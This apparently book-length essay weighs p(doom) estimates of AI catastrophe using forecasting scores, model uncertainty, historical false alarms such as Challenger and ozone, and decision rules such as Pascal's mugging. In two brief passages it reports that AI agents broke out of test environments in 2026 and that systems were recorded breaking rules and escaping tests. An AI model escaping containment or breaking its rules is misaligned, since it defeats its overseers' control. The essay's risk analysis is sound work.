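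A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how impacts become rarer with size, so they can estimate the frequency of one larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The course of AI depends on inventions and politics, which follow no law like the one relating the size of impacts to their frequency. Forecasters can't tell whether people could control human-level AI from how much computation it would need, even if some are right to assume that it would need about as much as the brain.

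titotal gives an example of how little data may help even when there is plenty. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Extending the line to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. If the line bent downwards very slightly, the answer would be a thousand or more times smaller.

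The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Forecasters might still earn trust through a good record. In September 2025, three years after the tournament ended, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced its first accuracy results. Such results can show who understood the near future best. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who always calls elections correctly gains no authority on alien landings, and that AI extinction is about equally remote from any subject on which forecasters have shown skill.

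### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Their most original argument is that a forecaster's track record may not reveal a huge error about rare events. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. He therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

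A common way to grade forecasters is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gave the outcome 99% scores −0.01, and someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6. F should beat G over enough forecasts, but we need to know how many that takes.

The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in 100. G loses about 0.0025 points on average on those events, or about 0.000025 points per forecast over all events. Luck moves a single score by about 0.3 points. Averaging over N forecasts divides the effect of luck by the square root of N, so luck shrinks to the size of the gap when the square root of N is about 12,000, which makes N around 150 million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared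 errors. At ten forecasts a day, a hundred million would take 27,000 years.

The calculation is correct for overall scores, but an auditor could find the error more easily by looking only at the events to which G gave 1%. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them happens. If none does, the auditor has reason to think G's figures are too high. In the original set-up, where many of the true probabilities are not much below 1%, she would need a few thousand 1% forecasts, which means a few hundred thousand forecasts in all. That is still a lot, but she could pool forecasts from many people who share G's habit.

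But a forecaster could pass such a test on floods and lottery draws without understanding AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore a bigger problem for the estimates than the hundred million is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so one who is unsure across a wide range has a reason to report a figure near the top of it. But a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should report about 0.5%. That is near the top of her range, but it is also the probability she actually gives to the disaster.

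They add that concern about extinction leads people to take up forecasting, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. They leave aside reasons estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. titotal lists biases in both directions. Films make an AI attack easy to picture, which raises estimates, while the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present lowers them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

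### What survives the replies

Defenders of forecasting, such as AI Impacts, reply that every policy depends on a guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guess down. A legislator who votes against a safety rule because the risk is "negligible" has made an estimate too, but her colleagues can't tell whether she means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Stating estimates in numbers rather than words can expose a contradiction. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance that AI agents will shut down a national power grid, and says that such a shutdown would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate, so she has to change at least one of the three figures.

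A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about existential risk also weakens their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what would raise it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high too. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the burden of proof doesn't answer this, because it is about who must justify a restriction, and the reader was asking how large the danger is.

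Even if their estimates are inaccurate, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did. AI Impacts points out that this would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no figure in the table can justify a policy alone. The difference between 3% and 10% may be a matter of wording, so a bill that makes sense at one figure but not the other has little justification. But their argument doesn't support a confident estimate of one in a million either. They are more hopeful about forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because people can eventually check them.

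### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. *Model uncertainty* is the chance that the argument is itself mistaken, and Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg expressed its effect in a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed.

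Suppose someone argues that a risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one in ten million. Adding the roughly one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound barely changes this, so the total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

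For AI, the chance that an argument is mistaken is much larger than 1 in 1,000. A sceptic might have an argument that puts the risk at one in a million and think it 90% likely to be sound. If she would put the risk at 2% without the argument, her overall estimate should be about 0.2%, which is 2,000 times the argument's figure. The formula also lowers high estimates. If someone has an argument that implies a 90% chance of doom, thinks it 50% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 4% without it, his overall estimate should be 47%.

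The weak point is the figure for what happens if the argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can supply it, so even a careful forecaster has to guess. titotal warns against basing that guess on modesty, because knowing little about a danger is no reason to give it a probability as high as 5%. In his example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes says there is a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

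### A checklist for a quoted p(doom)

1. **What is the outcome?** Extinction, permanent disempowerment and the death of a tenth of humanity are different events.
2. **By when?** A 10% chance within a decade is far more alarming than a 10% chance with no date.
3. **What does it assume people will do?** Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that the risk from a large asteroid may look close to zero because people would deflect it, which is no reason to cancel the deflection. A low figure for AI may likewise assume that governments will act.
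4. **Who answered, and who didn't?** Look for the response rate and for what drew people to take part.
5. **Is it a median, a mean or one person's view?** Ask for the quartiles as well.
6. **How did the question ask for it?** Percentages and odds can give wildly different answers, and so can small changes of wording. The Institute itself had to revise a report on its panel after an error over how it had framed a question (Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).
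7. **What is it based on, and what would change it?** A person who can't name any evidence that would move the figure is reporting a mood.

In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, said that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. The 10% is correct for the 2024 survey. But respondents were asked about disempowerment as well as death, the main question gave no date and didn't mention continuing to build, and nine in ten of the people invited never replied. A fairer summary is that half of the researchers who answered in late 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would someday kill or permanently disempower humanity, and a quarter of respondents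 put the chance at 1% or less.

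## What past warnings show about false alarms and misses

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, and people often cite this in reply to any p(doom), high or low. But this would be true however great the danger had been, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it. Most famous warnings were about smaller disasters. Some of these were wrong, others were right but the people in charge ignored them, and a few looked wrong because people acted on them and removed the danger.

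### Famines and a flu that never came

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer people, and world food production grew faster than the population. Nobody can credit the warning with preventing the disaster, because Ehrlich wrote that no crash program could stop it, and plant breeders had already developed the high-yielding wheat that helped feed India. He projected population growth forward but assumed that farming could hardly improve. Forecasters make the same mistake about AI, whether their forecasts are alarming or reassuring, when they project progress in only one of capabilities and safeguards and assume the other will stay as it is.

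The American swine flu campaign of 1976 was based on better evidence. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled that of the Spanish flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919. Scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and one theory of flu cycles predicted an epidemic in 1977. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

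About 40 million people got the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. By mid-December, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the program and later paid $83 million in compensation.

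Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But the response to a reasonable warning can still be badly designed. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, and its chief advocate of quick action thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine at that point. He had some reason to think so, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses reached people before massive outbreaks began. A legislator who hears an AI warning can ask which measures merely prepare for the danger and which could do harm even if the danger never arrives.

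### How many alarms were false

The swine flu campaign is one of only four confirmed false alarms in the best-known attempt to count them. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* described hazards for which warnings came long before action, such as asbestos, where the first clear warning dates from 1898. Critics of precaution replied that governments also regulate dangers that don't exist. The editors asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched for some themselves and wrote a chapter about them for the second volume.

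They searched publications and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

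| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

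Hansen and Tickner found 4 false alarms among 88 cases, but they started from cases that critics had complained about, so their sample can't show how common false alarms are among all warnings. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

The definition also leaves out alarms that people believed but governments did not act on. The MMR scare was false and led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner suggest that the total may be low partly because regulators, who face lawsuits and slow procedures, seldom act on weak evidence. If so, the figure shows more about how hard it is to pass a regulation than about how often warnings are right.

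*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) argues that an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. The objection has some merit, since the list counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

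They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses. That may be true, but they can't show it from this sample, because nobody searched for misses in the same way. It is safer to conclude that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since at least some of the dangers on them, including ozone depletion and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, were real.

### *Challenger* and the comfort of a clean record

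*Challenger* is the standard example of a correct warning that managers overruled. Six months before the launch, the engineer Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", as Price recounts. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman noted that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, which implied that NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implied a loss about every 100 days.

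Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets gave a usable base rate for the shuttle, since 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but this confused how safe the shuttle needed to be with how safe it was.

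Earlier flights also reassured managers. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle program's 25th mission, after 24 safe returns. If the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.99 to the 24th power). If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so it gave little reason to prefer either one, even though they were a thousand times apart.

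The record was not really clean either, because hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on some earlier flights. Managers noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge hasn't collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

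The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 caused no permanent loss of control. Treating that as proof of safety would repeat the mistake of NASA's managers before the Challenger disaster, who were reassured when shuttles returned safely with eroded seals. However, the eroded seals were direct evidence about the part that later failed, while break-ins during a hacking test are much less direct evidence about whether AI could take power from humanity.

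### When a warning removes the evidence for itself

In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Because most people never noticed a disaster, it was easy to think there had been no danger. Critics still called ozone depletion a false alarm in the 1990s, which is why it is on Hansen and Tickner's list.

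The Y2K problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics note that countries such as Italy and South Korea, which spent much less, also had few problems. Defenders reply that engineers had found real faults in tests, and that countries that started late relied less on computers or benefited from repairs software suppliers had already made. Probably some of the work prevented serious failures and some was waste, but nobody knows how much of each.

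The dispute over ozone is easier to settle because scientists measured the damage before governments acted and could explain it chemically. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the rules worked or were unnecessary. To have any chance of settling that argument, someone would need to record what the systems did in tests before the restrictions and compare places with different rules.

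### A doomsday claim that physicists could check

In 2008 the physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

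CERN asked five physicists to examine these fears. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) started with cosmic rays, particles from space that can have far more energy than anything in the collider. Since the Earth formed, more than 30,000 billion billion of them have struck it with at least the collider's energy. These collisions are equivalent to running the whole experimental program about 100,000 times, and they have not destroyed the Earth.

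But the comparison has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore added further arguments:

- Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. No experiment had confirmed this directly, so they also considered what would happen if it were wrong.
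- A stable black hole with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, even at cosmic-ray speeds. Billions would have built up there by now, without any visible effect.
- A stable black hole without a charge would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are extremely dense, and would soon destroy it. Astronomers can see many such stars that are very old.

The collisions reach temperatures above a trillion degrees, and a strangelet would break apart at far lower temperatures. The reviewers compared the chance of making one to the chance of producing an ice cube in a furnace. They said the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for an initial test of the assumption behind this argument.

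Several arguments that don't share assumptions are much safer than one, because they leave less room for a hidden mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, spoke elsewhere of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That number leaves out model uncertainty. Four of the five reviewers also worked for CERN, which had an obvious interest in the result, but readers can know that white dwarfs exist without trusting CERN.

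Physicists could dismiss the claim about the collider because the people who made it had described a mechanism, and because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, in places where a disaster would be visible. Protons also behave the same way in a star as in a collider tunnel. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record, and each new model may behave differently from the last, so a review of AI can't yet be as conclusive. A confident dismissal of AI risk therefore needs support other than the collider example, though the lack of such evidence doesn't make catastrophe likely.

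### Why nobody records the end of the world

The Earth's survival alone would have been weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to ask how often they happen would be living somewhere that had so far escaped them. This is a *selection effect*, in which the way evidence reaches people filters out some possible results.

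To get around this selection effect, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. They also used the Earth's relatively late formation to argue that natural disasters able to sterilise a planet happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this calculation assumes the disasters would be as effective at preventing planets from forming as at destroying them later. This objection weakens their bound but doesn't remove the selection effect.

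The deadlier the disaster, the more this effect distorts the historical record. Imagine 100 planets, 50 of which suffer a giant volcanic eruption that intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving. Historians then exist on 5 of the planets that had an eruption and on all 50 that did not, so only 5 in 55, or 9%, find traces of one. If the chance of survival is 90%, 45 in 95 find traces, or 47%, which is close to the true figure of half. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain why people can expect a large catastrophe in the near future without expecting to find traces of a recent one.

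History is a reasonable guide to disasters that kill thousands or even millions, such as epidemics and industrial accidents, because survivors write about them and near misses leave evidence. If a warning of AI catastrophe implies that smaller disasters should come first, a sceptic can fairly ask why none have happened.

Even for extinction, a long record of survival provides some evidence about the risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. They concluded that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

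They then tested whether the selection effect invalidates the argument. If humans needed a long time to develop science, only a lucky species would survive long enough to do the calculation. But when extinction is very common, most of the species that survive to do it are ones that developed science unusually early, so their histories should be short, and ours is long. In the simplest model, correcting for the effect raised the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction could be much larger if science always takes a fixed, very long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

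However, humans did not face engineered viruses or advanced AI during those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limit offers no similar guarantee for risks that our ancestors did not face.

### What repeated false alarms do to the listener

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. When that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

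The study counted casualties and did not observe what people did, so it cannot confirm the obvious explanation, that people had learned to ignore the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States how they respond to warnings. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they took protective action, and residents' guesses about that share were unrelated to the true figure. People may exaggerate how sensibly they behave, so the survey doesn't refute the casualty figures. Together, the studies suggest that repeated false alarms can lead to deaths, but not that people inevitably stop responding.

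People can see within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning of AI extinction that gives no date never expires. It can't become a false alarm, though listeners may tire of it anyway. If 2027, the year Coxon named, passes safely, that counts against his timing but not against researchers who never made the prediction.

### A base rate for AI

Suppose a historian lists ten technologies that serious people once feared would end humanity, and none did. If each had carried a 50% risk, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so the list would be strong evidence against the view that new technologies are usually that dangerous. If each had carried a 5% risk, the chance would be about 60%. The list therefore can't be used to distinguish a 5% risk from a negligible one, even before allowing for the selection effect. The historian would also have to justify treating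 AI as comparable to the technologies on the list, which is the reference class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

Failed predictions of doom are better evidence about the people who make them than about the danger. They show that people predict doom whether or not there is danger, so a prediction without supporting evidence should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk. Unsupported reassurances should also count for little, because NASA's managers were confident too before the space shuttle disasters.

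History is most useful for comparing the evidence behind warnings. Ehrlich relied on a projected trend, and the swine flu campaign relied heavily on theories about flu cycles. The engineers who worried about *Challenger* had seen eroded seals, and the scientists who worried about ozone had a chemical mechanism and, later, measurements of a hole. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest giving more weight to a warning once measurements support its mechanism. By that standard, the warning about AI is partly supported. Researchers have recorded systems breaking rules and escaping tests, but the claim that people could never recover control still rests on argument.

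## Deciding how much a small chance of catastrophe should count

A reader who has weighed the surveys and the history might put the chance that AI will cause an extreme scenario this century at 2%. She still has to decide how much that chance should count. The catastrophe will probably never happen, but the loss would be so large that ignoring it seems reckless. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for such choices, but each leads to bad decisions in some cases.

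### Expected value and the unarmed mugger

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*. Like expected loss, this is calculated by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability, but the total includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, so under this rule it beats saving one person for certain, even though it will save nobody 99 times in 100. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that people who follow the rule will often fail, but argues that a career spent on a 1% existential risk can still be worthwhile because so much is at stake.

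The usual defence of the rule is that someone who faces the same gamble often enough will get an average result close to the expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and may never face enough gambles for the luck to even out. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so the luck can even out across all of them. This reply works well for road safety, where a country makes thousands of separate choices, but badly for extinction, because everyone shares the same outcome and nobody gets a second try.

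Maximizing expected value also leads to strange choices about long shots. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The casino pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and the list of prizes never ends, so the expected value is infinite. A player who follows the rule should therefore pay any price for a game in which she will win $4 or less three times in four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls it absurd to claim that a rational person should pay millions to play.

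*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a similar problem without infinite sums. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Multiplying the prize by its probability gives an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

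The mugger never gave any evidence. He asked for Pascal's probability first and then invented a promise large enough to outweigh it, which he could have done with any probability above zero. One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. Pascal says so early in Bostrom's story, when he doubts that the mugger could repay 20,000 livres, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it more than ten times less credible, a bigger promise has a lower expected value. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations.

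### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to justify refusing Pascal's mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton's own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, just high enough to dismiss the mugger's offer.

But whether a risk falls below a cut-off depends on how finely somebody divides it. A comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates, very roughly, that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who ignored all risks below 10 in a million would never look. On these figures, if she crossed one road a day without looking for 70 years, she would have a nearly one in five chance of being hurt.

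AI companies could make the same mistake by judging each new model separately. If every release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand releases across the industry would carry a total risk of almost 10%. A regulator who uses a cut-off should therefore apply it to a whole policy, not to each release.

A cut-off can even lead people to ignore a certain death, according to *Against the de minimis principle*. (*De minimis* is a legal term for matters too small to bother with.) Suppose a chemical leak will kill exactly one person in a city of ten million. Each resident's risk is 1 in 10 million, which may be below the cut-off even though someone is certain to die.

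Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe another problem with using a cut-off. A chance of creating one good life counts in full if it is just above the cut-off, while a chance of creating more lives than there are atoms in the universe counts for almost nothing if it is just below, even though the two probabilities may be practically the same. The problem arises wherever the cut-off is set. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who treat a possibility as having zero probability won't take any bet on it. A legislator who rounded the probability of AI catastrophe down to zero would thus refuse to spend even a dollar on preventing it.

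Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes known low chances, such as the odds of winning a lottery, from low credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works. Rounding down to zero seems easier to justify when the credence reflects ignorance. Someone who puts an untested mechanism at one in a trillion usually means "almost certainly not" and couldn't explain why the number shouldn't be one in a billion.

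### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas also show why nobody has found a rule without unwelcome consequences. In their example, a woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one worth 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking because it makes the prize ten times bigger and lowers the probability by only a thousandth. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which have left her ticket with less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

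Beckstead and Thomas call a rule reckless if it approves the whole series of swaps, and timid if it rejects at least one, however much the prize grows. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. They find all three options unpalatable and endorse none. Timid rules, for example, often put an upper limit on how good things can get. If many good lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to that limit, helping millions of poor people on Earth would hardly count.

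Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition, but he argues that people who reject such "fanatical" conclusions have to accept worse ones.

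He also thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one. These studies are a good reason to distrust the feeling that 1% is practically nothing, but a much weaker reason to accept a gamble at 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that a consistent fanatic would have to keep pursuing tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible.

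A legislator doesn't need to solve this paradox to think about AI, because under all of the rules she should count a 2% risk, even though they give different answers for a risk of one in a quadrillion.

### When a warning becomes a mugging

An estimated chance of several percent is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes do with warnings about AI. The mugging objection is that some probabilities are too small to act on even if they are correct. A 5% chance is nearly twice the chance of rolling a double six, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The estimate may still be badly wrong, but that is a separate objection, to be settled by examining the evidence behind the estimate.

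That objection has some force against an estimate of one in a billion. For the eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is eight lives, and many ordinary dangers are worse. To make such a risk the world's top priority, a campaigner has to count the vast number of people who might live in the future. Whenever a sceptic lowers the probability, the campaigner can add more future people, just as the mugger can always increase his promise.

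How a small probability was estimated also matters. If astronomers calculated from measured orbits that an asteroid had a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth, it would make sense to pay for another telescope. Nobody can measure a one in a billion risk from AI or distinguish it from one in a trillion, so an expected loss calculated from that figure could easily be a thousand times too high.

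A person may have only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe even when the risk of it is substantial. If the risk is 5% and a law removes one ten-thousandth of it, the law has a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Working on that law may still be worth a legislator's time, just as looking both ways is worth a pedestrian's time. One signature on a petition has a far smaller chance of making the difference, and at some point the objection to acting on tiny chances applies again.

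### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Most of these rules need a probability, and the estimates for AI are poor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has examined what governments should do in that situation, rejects the broad precautionary principle, which tells them to act against a possible harm even without proof that it will happen. Precautions can also harm people, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did, so a government that took the principle literally could neither act nor refrain from acting.

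Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. He thinks it can make sense for regulators to take special measures against a catastrophe when they can't reliably estimate how likely it is. They might even follow *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that they must consider what the measures cost and what new risks they create.

Maximin works only if one option has a clearly better worst case. If companies keep building more powerful AI, the worst case is extinction. But if governments stop them, the worst case might be a pandemic that AI could have prevented, and that pandemic could conceivably kill everyone too. A legislator then has to judge which outcome is more plausible, so she needs at least a rough probability. Sunstein's principle is most helpful for measures that impose a small burden compared with the threat and don't create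 a comparable danger of their own.

### Who has to prove what

Price argues that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". Commercial aviation has, by his estimate, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens humanity. Even the 0.38% chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 is 38,000 times that limit.

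Price places the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, including experts in the field. He thinks an AI researcher who calls the risk negligible should ask how likely they are to be wrong, and compare that with how certain they need to be when the stakes are this high. He doesn't think weak data excuse anyone from making this comparison, because risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

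Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy requires large sacrifices, and more from some people than from others. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. A small company that relies on such models would give up a definite benefit to prevent a danger that others only suspect.

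People also interpret the same probability very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. This is one more reason a probability alone can't justify a law.

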